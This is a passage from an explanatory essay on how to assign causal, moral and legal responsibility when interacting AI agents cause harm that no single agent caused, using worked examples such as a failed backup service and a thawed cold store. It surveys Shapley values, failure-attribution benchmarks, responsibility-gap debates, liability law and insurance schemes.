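When all eleven agents withdraw, five others would have to stay before one agent's choice became decisive, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/6. The arithmetic is the same in Chockler and Halpern's example of an election won by 11 votes to 0.

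The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides a fixed total among the agents. The calculation covers every order in which the eleven agents could withdraw one at a time. In each order, the agent whose withdrawal stops the service gets all the credit for the failure, and each agent's share is its average credit across all the orders. The service always stops when the sixth agent leaves, and each agent is sixth in one eleventh of the orders, so each gets 1/11.

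Now suppose that only six agents withdraw. The results change a good deal:

| Measure | All 11 withdraw | Exactly 6 withdraw | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No agent is a cause | Each of the 6 is a cause | Would changing this agent alone have prevented the failure? |
| NESS test | Each of the 11 is a cause | Each of the 6 is a cause | Did this agent contribute at all? |
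| Degree of responsibility | 1/6 each | 1 each | How close was this agent to making the difference? |
| Shapley value | 1/11 each | 1/6 each | How should we divide a fixed total? |

Shapley shares always add up to 1, because in every order of withdrawal exactly one agent's withdrawal stops the service. The degrees of responsibility add up to 1.83 when all eleven agents withdraw and to 6 when six do. They need not add up to 1, because each degree compares one agent with its own hypothetical alternative. An investigator who used the degrees to split a repair bill would therefore collect more than the amount due.

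The but-for test gives awkward results when an outcome requires six agents to withdraw. If exactly six do, each is a cause, but if a seventh joins them, none is. Each agent's degree of responsibility changes less abruptly, from 1 to 1/2. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites evidence that this measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

The degree can still give surprising results when components differ in size. Suppose one firm lends five of the eleven computers and six firms lend one each, and again everyone withdraws. Every firm's degree is 1/2, because the large firm's choice would be decisive if one small firm stayed, and each small firm's choice would be decisive if the large firm stayed. The Shapley value gives the large firm 5/7 and each small firm 1/21, which seems much fairer for dividing a cost.

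### What the firms could have known and done

Causing a failure is different from being to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* illustrates this with ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman who fires the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

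Suppose a firm in the backup service had thought there was a 10% chance that all the other agents would withdraw at the same time as its own, and a 90% chance that none would. Its degree of blame would be 1/10 of 1/6, or 1/60. A firm that never considered the possibility would score zero. This would reward ignorance, so investigators should use the beliefs of a careful firm in the same position.

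Another approach is to ask who could have prevented the failure. *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) describes two driverless cars that crash at a junction. Either car could have prevented the crash by stopping, so both are responsible. In the backup service, no single agent could have guaranteed that the service kept running, but any six could have done so together. This is probably the most useful result for the operator, because it suggests that persuading six firms to commit their computers, whatever electricity costs, would prevent another failure.

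Yazdanpanah and colleagues also separate responsibility from accountability. They define an agent as accountable only if someone gave it the task and it was able to do it. Nobody had given any of the eleven agents the task of keeping the service running, so none of them is accountable for the failure by that definition.

### What the calculations need

All of these measures depend on a causal model, which sets out how the components affect one another and the outcome. The backup service follows a simple, known rule, but the forty agents in the machine-parts marketplace do not. An investigator would have to estimate how each agent responds to the others' prices, and a mistake in the model would change the shares of responsibility.

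The model also has to include timing. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, so Billy is not a cause, even though his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Similarly, if the eleven agents withdrew one after another, the service had failed before the last five left, so those five were not causes. The investigator needs records with accurate times to establish the order of events.

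Checking a claim about what would have happened requires running the system again with one thing changed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states this requirement in its title. AI agents can respond differently to the same input, so a single replay is weak evidence. If the service fails in 18 of 20 unchanged replays and in 17 of 20 with agent 4 kept running, the difference could easily be due to chance.

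The number of replays doubles with each added agent. Eleven agents have 2,048 possible combinations of staying and withdrawing, and forty have about 1.1 trillion. An investigator can instead estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. With forty equally important agents, a sample of 1,000 orders could take 40,000 runs, and each estimated share would still be uncertain by about 40% in either direction.

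### Choosing what counts as normal

The investigator must also decide what each agent would have done if it had behaved normally. This choice can matter more than the choice of formula. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* shows that the degree of responsibility depends on which alternatives the model includes.

Suppose all eleven agents are absent when the service fails, but some of them always switch off at night and had told everyone so. If the investigator treats those absences as normal, the calculation covers only the other agents:

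| Agents normally off at night | Shapley share of each other agent | Degree of each other agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/11 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

If five agents are normally off, responsibility for the whole failure is divided among the other six, and each one's Shapley share nearly doubles. If six are normally off, the service would have failed that night even if every agent had behaved normally, so none of the other five is a cause. The investigator should then look instead at whoever approved a timetable that left too few computers running.

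The computers did the same thing in all three cases. After a failure, each firm has a reason to argue that its own agent's absence was normal, and formulas cannot settle that argument. The service's rules should therefore state what each agent is expected to do, preferably before anyone has money at stake.

### Finding the culprit from logs

Replays take a lot of computing, so researchers have tried having a language model identify the agent that caused a failure from the logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a collection for testing this approach, with 184 failures from 127 systems in which AI agents worked together on tasks such as finding information online.

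Three experts labelled each failure with the responsible agent and the step at which it made the "decisive error". An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, which is a but-for test. If several errors qualified, the experts chose the earliest. The labelling took about 84 hours, and the experts were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They judged what a correction would have changed without rerunning the systems to check.

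Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. When it read a whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time. It found the right step more often when it read one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guesses.

Newer methods do considerably better. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also used GPT-4o, but had it map how information passed between agents and trace the error backwards. It then considered up to four suspects and judged whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked newer models, including Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The short logs in Who&When have up to 10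 steps, while the long ones have up to 130:

| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o with error tracing | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Opus 5's 82% probably represents 23 correct answers on only 28 long logs, a test-set size that fits Zheng and colleagues' percentages, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 63% to 94%. Even the best models identify the wrong step about half the time in short logs and more often in long ones. These results are accurate enough to help a person decide where to look first, but not to justify accusing a firm.

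Zheng and colleagues also found that some models contain more information about the error than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small open model. The classifier found the right step in 48% of short logs, compared with at most 14% for the model's written answers. An investigator could use this technique only on a model whose internal activity they can access.

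Better records also help identify the step that caused a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with full records of what each agent received, its instructions and how the system was organised. Software that could search these records found the right step 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it had only the agents' outputs. Letting it replay parts of the run raised the figure to 33%.

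Chen and colleagues also assign responsibility by a different rule from Who&When. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. Chen and colleagues would hold the checker responsible, because the system could still have recovered until the checker failed. Under the Who&When rule, the first agent would be responsible, because its error came first and correcting it would have saved the task. A firm could therefore change which agent is held responsible, using the same log, by choosing different analysis software.

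A more serious problem for emergent behaviour is that every failure in Who&When has a decisive error. The backup service failure has none, because correcting any one withdrawal changes nothing. A program that must always name an agent would still pick one of the eleven. *BLADE* (2026) reports tests on a newer collection that includes errors planted by researchers. Planting an error makes the right answer more certain, but there is still a responsible agent to find. Before relying on such a program, an investigator should test it on failures known to have no single cause and count how often it correctly names no agent.

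Software can divide responsibility among components instead of identifying a single one as the cause. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a method by Ma and colleagues that does this using Shapley values.

Even a correct result identifies only an agent, and someone must still connect that agent to a person or firm. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes drawing a causal graph of the AI systems, their developers, their deployers and their users. Courts would examine what each system was built to pursue, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as evidence of the choices people made. This seems most promising when somebody made a bad choice. If all eleven firms chose a sensible rule, the graph would show how the failure happened but would not identify anyone at fault.

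### The Accountability Horizon theorem

*The Accountability Horizon*, published in April 2026, makes a much stronger claim. It presents a theorem that when AI agents become autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once:

1. Attributability: a party gets a share only if its own action affected the probability of the outcome.
2. Foreseeability: a party's share cannot exceed the probability that it could have assigned to the outcome when it acted.
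3. Non-vacuity: at least one party gets a share above some minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to exactly 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain both people and AI agents. For example, one agent might propose trades that another carries out, and a human trader's response might influence the next proposal. The paper scores each agent's autonomy from 0 to 1 by multiplying how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

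The argument is short. Some outcomes depend only on the parties in the loop, so condition 1 excludes everyone else. If the least autonomous agent in the loop scores A, the paper argues that no party in it can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − A. Condition 2 then limits each share to 1 − A, so n parties can carry at most n × (1 − A) between them. Condition 4 requires a total of 1, which is impossible when

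A > 1 − 1/n

where n is the size of the smallest such loop. For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If A is 0.7, each party can carry at most 0.3, so the total is 0.9 and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. For a loop of ten, the threshold is 0.9, because more parties are available to carry a share.

The theorem does not apply without a loop of this kind, however autonomous the agents are. The paper therefore suggests preventing agents from adapting to their human reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions. The two booksellers' loop contained only programs, so the theorem does not apply to it either.

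*The Accountability Horizon* tests the result on 3,000 randomly generated systems, each with five people and five agents. Some responsibility was left over in every system above the threshold with a mixed loop, and in none below it. But the tests calculated the leftover amount with the theorem's own formula, so they were almost certain to agree with it. The paper acknowledges that the tests check only internal consistency. Nobody has yet measured these autonomy scores in a real network, and the scores in the paper's hospital and trading examples are invented.

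### Which assumptions carry the result

Conditions 1, 2 and 4 produce the contradiction without condition 3. Conditions 2 and 4 can conflict even without AI or a feedback loop. Suppose a van driver takes a bend slightly too fast, with a 1% chance of crashing, and crashes. Condition 2 limits the driver's share of responsibility to 1%, but condition 4 requires the shares to add up to 100%, so 99% is left unassigned.

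The paper also claims that a suitable division always exists below the threshold, but this assumes that the parties' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1. The van driver's case shows that the sum can be less than 1, so the threshold does not cleanly separate systems in which responsibility can be divided from those in which it cannot.

The argument about foresight also has a gap, because the theorem leaves out the outcome's ordinary frequency, which the appendix includes in its calculation. Suppose the backup service fails on 80% of summer evenings. Everyone can then foresee a failure with 80% confidence without predicting what any particular agent will do. But according to the theorem, if the agents' autonomy is 0.7, nobody can foresee it with more than 30% confidence.

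Condition 1 has a different problem. The paper traces the condition to the NESS test, but the formula changes one party's action and checks whether the outcome becomes more or less likely, which is closer to a but-for test. If a high electricity price always makes all eleven agents withdraw, changing one agent's action has no effect on the outcome. No party could then receive a share of responsibility, even though all eleven agents are causes under the NESS test.

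### Whether the law needs all four conditions

Legal systems do not generally meet condition 4, since sometimes nobody is liable for an accident and the injured person bears the loss. The paper defends the condition with a principle of Roman law that every actionable harm has a defendant. But "actionable" already means that the law allows a claim against somebody, so the principle does not show that every harm must have a responsible party.

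Condition 2 is also stricter than most law. Courts commonly ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm, and a defendant who should have foreseen it can be liable for all of it. Courts don't usually reduce the van driver's liability to 1% just because the crash was unlikely.

Shared liability avoids the theorem because the shares need not add up to 1. Under joint and several liability, for example, each defendant can be liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. *The Accountability Horizon* cites this doctrine as a precedent for the arrangements needed above its threshold. It also accepts that the impossibility result no longer holds if condition 1 requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

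Strict liability avoids the theorem by dropping condition 2, since a party can be strictly liable for harm it could not have foreseen. Legislators could make the operator of the backup service liable for every failure, whatever the agents did. The theorem does not rule out such a rule, though it might be unfair or discourage people from offering the service.

A duty to monitor avoids the problem more simply. If the eleven firms paid an operator to keep at least six computers available, the operator would be accountable for neglecting that duty, and nobody would need to calculate its share of the cause.

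## Making someone answer and pay when no component was at fault

Suppose three service firms each run an AI agent at a warehouse company's cold store. The first firm's agent pauses the coolers for up to 30 minutes when electricity is expensive. The second firm's agent schedules lorries to load during the pauses, because open doors waste less power while the coolers are off. After each pause, the third firm's agent runs the coolers at full power to bring the temperature back down. This pushes the building into a higher electricity tariff, so the first agent pauses the coolers again. One night the loop continues until morning, and a merchant's frozen fish, worth €900,000, thaws.

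Each firm had tested its own agent, and every agent followed its instructions. Changing any one of the three rules would have kept the fish frozen. The merchant wants someone to explain what happened and someone to pay, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves blame.

### The dispute over responsibility gaps

Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the idea that an operating manual passes control of a machine from its maker to its user. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. A learning machine upsets this division because it changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. A machine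 that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors, so the lift's error need not be a flaw in the product.

The cold store's three agents can create a responsibility gap even if none of them learns. Each agent's manual may be accurate, but no manual describes the three together. Matthias's argument about learning does not cover a gap that comes from combining agents.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that systems can create gaps without learning, as large bureaucracies did long before AI. They distinguish four gaps, which affect the cold store differently:

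| Gap | What is missing | In the cold store |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | Perhaps nobody does |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | Each firm can explain its own agent, but not the loop |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | Arises only if a public body relied on the agents |
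| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm, and are able and willing to do so | Nobody thought that checking the combination was their job |

Only the gap in active responsibility could have been closed in time to save the fish. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that gaps in culpability are a practical concern, because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

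The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but doubts that they matter much. As his critic Marc Champagne describes the argument in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Königs holds that a gap arises only when nobody has been careless or malicious. Careless people remain blameworthy, so everyone still has a reason to take care. Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. This reply is weak because a definition cannot show that anyone is worse off.

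The cold store suggests a better objection. Königs's argument covers each firm's care over its own agent, since a firm that had built a faulty one would still be to blame, but it does not cover precautions that nobody in particular has a duty to take. Every firm can do its own job carefully without anyone running the three agents together before connecting them.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are no responsibility gaps. Some harms are blameless, and the blame for the rest belongs to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. For them, the important question is whether a machine's risks are morally acceptable. Their account seems to describe the cold store most accurately, but it provides no way to pay for the fish.

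### Holding everyone responsible, or the nearest person

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, bases moral responsibility on harm instead of intentions. He proposes identifying the harm, tracing the network that caused it, and treating every member as fully responsible by default. Members who can show that they were not involved are excluded. The rest must change how they behave, and the process repeats until the outcome is acceptable. The aim is to prevent further harm, and Floridi separates this responsibility from legal liability, the duty to compensate for harm.

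He illustrates the idea with two Dutch Supreme Court cases. Cyclists in the Netherlands may ride two abreast, but not three. In 1948 the court held all three members of such a group responsible, including the two who had been riding lawfully before the third joined them, because any of them could easily have corrected the violation. In a 1931 case, four boats were moored side by side where only three were allowed. The court held only the fourth responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to move.

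The three firms at the cold store resemble the cyclists, because any of them could have broken the loop by slightly changing its rule. The eleven firms whose agents all withdrew from a shared backup service are harder to classify, because no single firm could have kept the service running. Unlike in both Dutch cases, nobody had set a limit in advance for the cold store. The law had already stated how many cyclists or boats were too many, so everyone could tell when a harmless combination became an offence.

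Floridi admits that his proposal can be unfair to people who could not have prevented the harm. He answers that everyone should know the rule in advance, so that they can restrain themselves and one another. He also concedes that the most cautious people may do most of the work of preventing harm, while reckless ones rely on them. That concern is stronger for companies than for cyclists, because a cautious firm might withdraw from the network and leave it to less careful competitors.

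Blame often falls on the person nearest the failure, even when they had little control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because blaming them protects the system's reputation and the people who designed it.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators relied on a reading that suggested there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about problems with the filter that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

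Emergent harm makes this kind of scapegoating more tempting because there is no faulty part to blame instead. Suppose the cold store's night supervisor had dismissed a temperature alarm after dozens of false ones. That would be the only visible human mistake, even though the supervisor had not chosen the agents or seen their rules, and had no authority to switch them off. Elish does not claim that such people are always innocent, and the Three Mile Island operators did make the accident worse. Her idea is best used to check an inquiry that blames one person, by asking whether that person had the information and power to prevent the harm.

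### Answering because of one's role

Under military law's doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates committed. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, lists three elements: a superior–subordinate relationship, actual or presumed knowledge of the crimes, and a failure to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

Some lawyers have suggested treating an autonomous weapon as the subordinate under the doctrine of command responsibility. Spadaro rejects this because the relationship between commander and subordinate has to be between people. A commander can train, discipline or prosecute a soldier, but not a weapon. The doctrine also requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a machine cannot form the necessary intention. For the same reason, the doctrine does not cover purely emergent harm, where no component did anything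 wrong.

Proving knowledge would be difficult too. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that commanders often lack the technical expertise to anticipate how an autonomous system will behave, so it is hard to say they should have known. This difficulty may be smaller for a group of machines than for one. Daniel Trusilo writes in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* that a swarm of drones can become more reliable as a whole while each drone becomes less predictable. A court could then reasonably ask whether the commander understood the swarm, without expecting them to predict each drone.

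Spadaro thinks the doctrine is still useful for defining a superior's duty to prevent crimes, and civilian rules can borrow that part. UK financial firms must already name a senior manager for each important area of their business. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The cold store could likewise name one manager to answer for how its agents work together. This manager would have to explain a failure but would not automatically be guilty of anything. They would also need the power to disconnect an agent, or they would become another crumple zone, blamed for failures they could not control.

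### What the merchant would have to prove

The merchant's contract with the warehouse company, like many storage contracts, allows claims only for negligence, so the merchant has to find a legal claim that fits the facts.

To establish negligence, the claimant must prove that someone owed it a duty of care, fell below the standard of a careful firm and caused a foreseeable loss. Causation is fairly easy to prove here because any firm could have prevented the loss by changing its rule, though it would be harder to prove for the backup service. The main obstacle is proving carelessness, because each firm can show that it tested its agent as thoroughly as its competitors do.

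A company can be liable even when it follows common practice. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios that would have warned the crews, although most tug owners did not supply radios either. Judge Learned Hand later gave a rough formula for carelessness, which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

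Suppose the loop has a 0.5% chance each year of destroying €900,000 of stock, an expected annual loss of €4,500. A separate thermostat that can overrule all three agents costs €2,000 a year and would prevent almost all of that loss, so under Hand's formula someone should have installed it. But nobody knew about the risk until the first accident, which warned every cold store operator. Negligence law may therefore protect the second victim of an emergent failure better than the first.

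The buyers who overpaid in the machine-parts marketplace face a further obstacle. They lost only money, whereas the fish was physical property, and courts in many countries rarely allow negligence claims for financial loss alone.

A product liability claim concerns the product rather than the maker's conduct. In the US, a person claiming defective design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. One alternative would be to limit the total length of the pauses each night, but the first firm can answer that its agent was safe with ordinary cooling equipment and that the third firm should have changed its own design instead. Courts also have to decide whether software is a product. An influential US legal guide, which Mukherjee and Chang cite, is written mainly for tangible goods.

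Under US law, the maker of a component part is generally liable only if the part itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial role in fitting it into a product and this made the product defective. Srinivasan objects that this rule assumes somebody selected the parts in advance. When one agent recruits another mid-task, a court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer had "assembled" anything. At the cold store, the warehouse company looks more like an assembler because it chose all three service firms, but it used the combination itself and did not sell it as a product.

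The merchant might instead argue that a firm should be liable for its agent's actions, as an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. An AI system has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the firm could be liable. A court could treat the agent's actions as the firm's own. But Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that legal responsibility for agents and machines still depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions the firm took, so the merchant would again have to prove negligence.

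Contracts made by agents are simpler, because a firm that lets a program buy and sell for it can generally expect to be bound by the deals. The United Nations' model law on automated contracting follows this approach, as Reed and colleagues note, except when the other side knew or should have known that the system was acting in an unintended way. This rule helps a supplier who wants to be paid for an agent's order, but not the merchant, who had no contract with the three service firms.

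Under strict liability, the merchant would not have to prove fault, only that an activity or thing covered by the rule caused its loss. Courts mostly limit strict liability to unusual dangers such as explosives and wild animals, and are unlikely to add software that runs a refrigerator. Legislators would have to extend the rule and decide which party would be liable.

### New rules in Europe and California

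The EU's new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The merchant cannot use it because only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as overpaying for a machine part.

Suppose instead that three similar agents control the heating in a block of flats, and a tenant is hospitalised with hypothermia. The tenant must prove that a product was defective and caused the injury. The directive treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products on it, including those connected to it. A firm can therefore no longer defend its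 agent just by showing that it was safe on its own, which is probably the directive's most important change for emergent harm.

The directive also makes the tenant's case easier to prove. Once the tenant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the firms to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the tenant shows that whatever is presumed is likely. The firms can then try to rebut the presumption. If several firms are liable for the same injury, the tenant can claim the full amount from any of them.

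But the tenant can still claim only if a product was defective. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the loop, each agent may have been as safe as people were entitled to expect, and so not defective. A firm also generally has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. If all three agents are equally suspect, the tenant may be unable to show that any one of them was likely defective.

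In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission proposed a remedy for that last difficulty. It would apply when firms cooperate to supply parts of a "commercial and technological unit", such as a smart-home system. If a victim could prove that at least one part had caused the harm in a way that made someone liable, but not which part, all the firms would be jointly liable. To decide whether the parts formed a unit, courts would consider whether the firms marketed them together, how much the parts depended on one another technically, and how specific the combination was.

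This would help a tenant whose landlord had bought the three agents as a package, but it would not help if the firms had never dealt with one another, or if no one was liable for any part of the system.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, had a similar limit. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, but the victim would normally still have had to prove the fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

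California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan complains that the law does not specify which company loses this defence when several companies' agents interact, but its wording seems broad enough to cover all of them. The larger gap is that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or point to other people's fault. The three service firms could still argue that they had acted carefully and that nobody could have foreseen the loop.

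Srinivasan suggests three ways for legislators to divide liability between companies: making each company liable for the whole loss, dividing liability by fault, or presuming that the developer of the agent that coordinated the others is mainly responsible. Dividing liability by fault doesn't work when nobody was at fault, and the cold store had no coordinating agent. Only the first option could help the merchant, and only if the law also made the companies liable without fault.

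### When one of the firms cannot pay

Suppose a legislature has done this, and a court gives the three firms shares of 50%, 30% and 20% of the merchant's €900,000 loss. The firm with the 30% share is insolvent and pays nothing. The outcome depends on how the law treats its €270,000:

| Rule | 50% firm pays | 30% firm pays | 20% firm pays | Merchant receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate liability | €450,000 | €0 | €180,000 | €630,000 |
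| Joint liability, with the shortfall shared in proportion | €642,857 | €0 | €257,143 | €900,000 |
| Nobody is liable | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

Under separate liability, each firm owes only its own share, so the merchant loses the €270,000 that the insolvent firm cannot pay. Under joint liability, the merchant can collect the whole amount, and the solvent firms cover the shortfall in proportion to their own shares, five to two. Each pays about 43% more than its original share.

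The merchant can also demand the full €900,000 from the 20% firm alone. That firm would then have to recover €642,857 from the 50% firm, and if that firm failed too, it would bear the entire loss. A small company might reasonably refuse to work with others on those terms. But the service firms can protect themselves better than the merchant can, because they could ask one another for proof of insurance before connecting their agents, while the merchant may not know who they are.

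Some laws compromise between joint and separate liability. Since 1986, California has held defendants who share fault for an injury jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only separately liable for pain and suffering. Such a compromise affects only the difference between the first two rows of the table, and the merchant loses far more if nobody is liable at all.

### Paying when nobody is liable

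Lawmakers could close that gap by making the operator of the shared system strictly liable. The merchant would then have a single, obvious defendant, and the warehouse company could recover some of what it paid from the service firms under its contracts with them. Nuclear law works similarly. In many countries, a plant's operator must pay for an accident even if it was not at fault, usually up to a limit, and victims do not have to sue its suppliers.

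The cold store's figures show how this could affect behaviour. Suppose the agents save the warehouse company €4,000 a year in running costs. If nobody is liable for the loop, the company keeps that saving and has little reason to spend €2,000 on the thermostat. If the company is strictly liable, its expected loss from using the agents without the thermostat is €4,500, which is more than they save. With the thermostat, it still gains about €2,000, so it would keep the agents and buy the thermostat.

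If the agents saved only €1,500 a year, the company would disconnect them. That would be sensible, because they would cost more than they saved once the fish was counted. But disconnecting them would be a mistake if they also benefited other people, for example by making a power cut less likely, since the company would pay for the harm without being paid for the benefit. Strict liability also depends on the company finding out about the risk. The company cannot know the 0.5% figure in advance any better than a court can, but it has a reason to pay for a joint test.

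Strict liability is not much use if the operator is insolvent, so it often comes with compulsory insurance. US nuclear operators must buy $500 million of cover for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute, which gives them all a reason to care about one another's safety. In Britain, a 2018 Act makes the insurer of a self-driving car pay people who are injured when the car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

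Insurers may be unwilling to cover AI agents at an affordable price. Insurers rely on claims being mostly independent, but one update to a widely used model could cause losses at a thousand cold stores on the same night. They also have few past accidents to base premiums on. If the law requires insurance that nobody sells, it effectively bans the agents. Capping each operator's liability and having the government cover larger losses would make insurance easier to buy, but taxpayers would be subsidising the risk.

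A compensation fund can pay victims without anyone being found liable. Since the 1980s, the US has had a fund for people injured by certain vaccines, financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Congress created it to protect the vaccine supply as well as compensate victims, because lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the market. In the UK, motor insurers fund a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar body could compensate victims of AI agents whose deployers nobody can trace.

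A fund with a flat fee does little to encourage care. Suppose 3,000 cold stores each face an expected loss of €4,500 a year and pay that amount into a fund. A company that spent €2,000 on a thermostat would reduce the fund's expected costs by almost €4,500, but its own fee would fall by only about €1.50. The fund should therefore charge less to companies that have installed a thermostat or passed a joint test, although checking this would make the fund more expensive to run.

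Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard University have proposed adapting the law on animals to AI systems, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* They classify systems by risk and by whether someone can be held accountable for them. A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, and a high-risk one is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. Low-risk systems without owners are like foxes, which society largely tolerates. High-risk systems without owners are like wolves, and regulation should keep them away from anything dangerous.

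The group also wants agents to carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owners and what they are allowed to do. To cover harm by untraceable agents, Weinstock suggests insurance pools, government funds or shared liability. He also suggests treating such agents somewhat like corporations, which can be sued in their own name. This would help victims only if the agent had money. Mukherjee and Chang mention a Roman arrangement for the same problem. A master could give an enslaved person a fund to do business with, and creditors could generally claim up to its value, even for deals he had not ordered. Lawmakers could similarly require a deposit for each agent before it makes contracts.

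The animal scheme works best when one system does the damage. All three agents at the cold store would count as Pomeranians, because each is low-risk and has an owner, but they caused the loss together. In 1837 a New York court held that when dogs with different owners killed sheep together, each owner was liable only for what their own dog had done. In 1931 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held each of two owners liable for all the damage their dogs had done to a flock. Under the British approach the fish merchant would recover the full loss, but that decision relied on a statute that made owners liable without proof of fault. The dogs had also plainly attacked the sheep, whereas none of the cold store's agents did anything harmful by itself.

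These arrangements would affect the cold store and others like it in different ways:

| Arrangement | When the merchant gets paid | Effect on care | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | Never | Weak, apart from concern for reputation | Too much, because others bear the losses |
| Strict operator liability | If it proves the agents caused the loss and the operator can pay | Strong for the operator, weaker for the service firms | Falls where the risk exceeds the benefit |
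| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | As above, even if the operator is insolvent | Strong if premiums reflect precautions | Stops if insurers refuse cover |
| Compensation fund | If its loss meets the fund's conditions | Weak with a flat fee | Little change, unless the fee is high |
| Harvard scheme | If an owner is liable, or from a pool if nobody can trace one | Strong for owners of risky systems, weak for harmless-looking groups | Restricts risky agents without owners |

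Strict operator liability with insurance seems best for a cold store or a marketplace, where one company decides who may connect. It should probably start with physical damage and injuries, because financial losses from a price spiral could spread to thousands of buyers and be impossible to insure. An open environment would need a compensation fund instead. Collecting fees from unregistered agents would be difficult, but companies that host agents or process their payments could collect some of the fees.

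Compensation alone would not give the merchant an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that a new liability rule can repair every kind of responsibility. An insurer might settle the claim privately, and the three firms might then connect their agents at another store. The law could require the warehouse company's named manager to give the merchant a written account of the loop, and require the service firms to supply the records needed to write it. Refusing should carry a separate penalty, so that a firm could not avoid explaining itself by settling the claim.

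## Changing the rules when no one broke them

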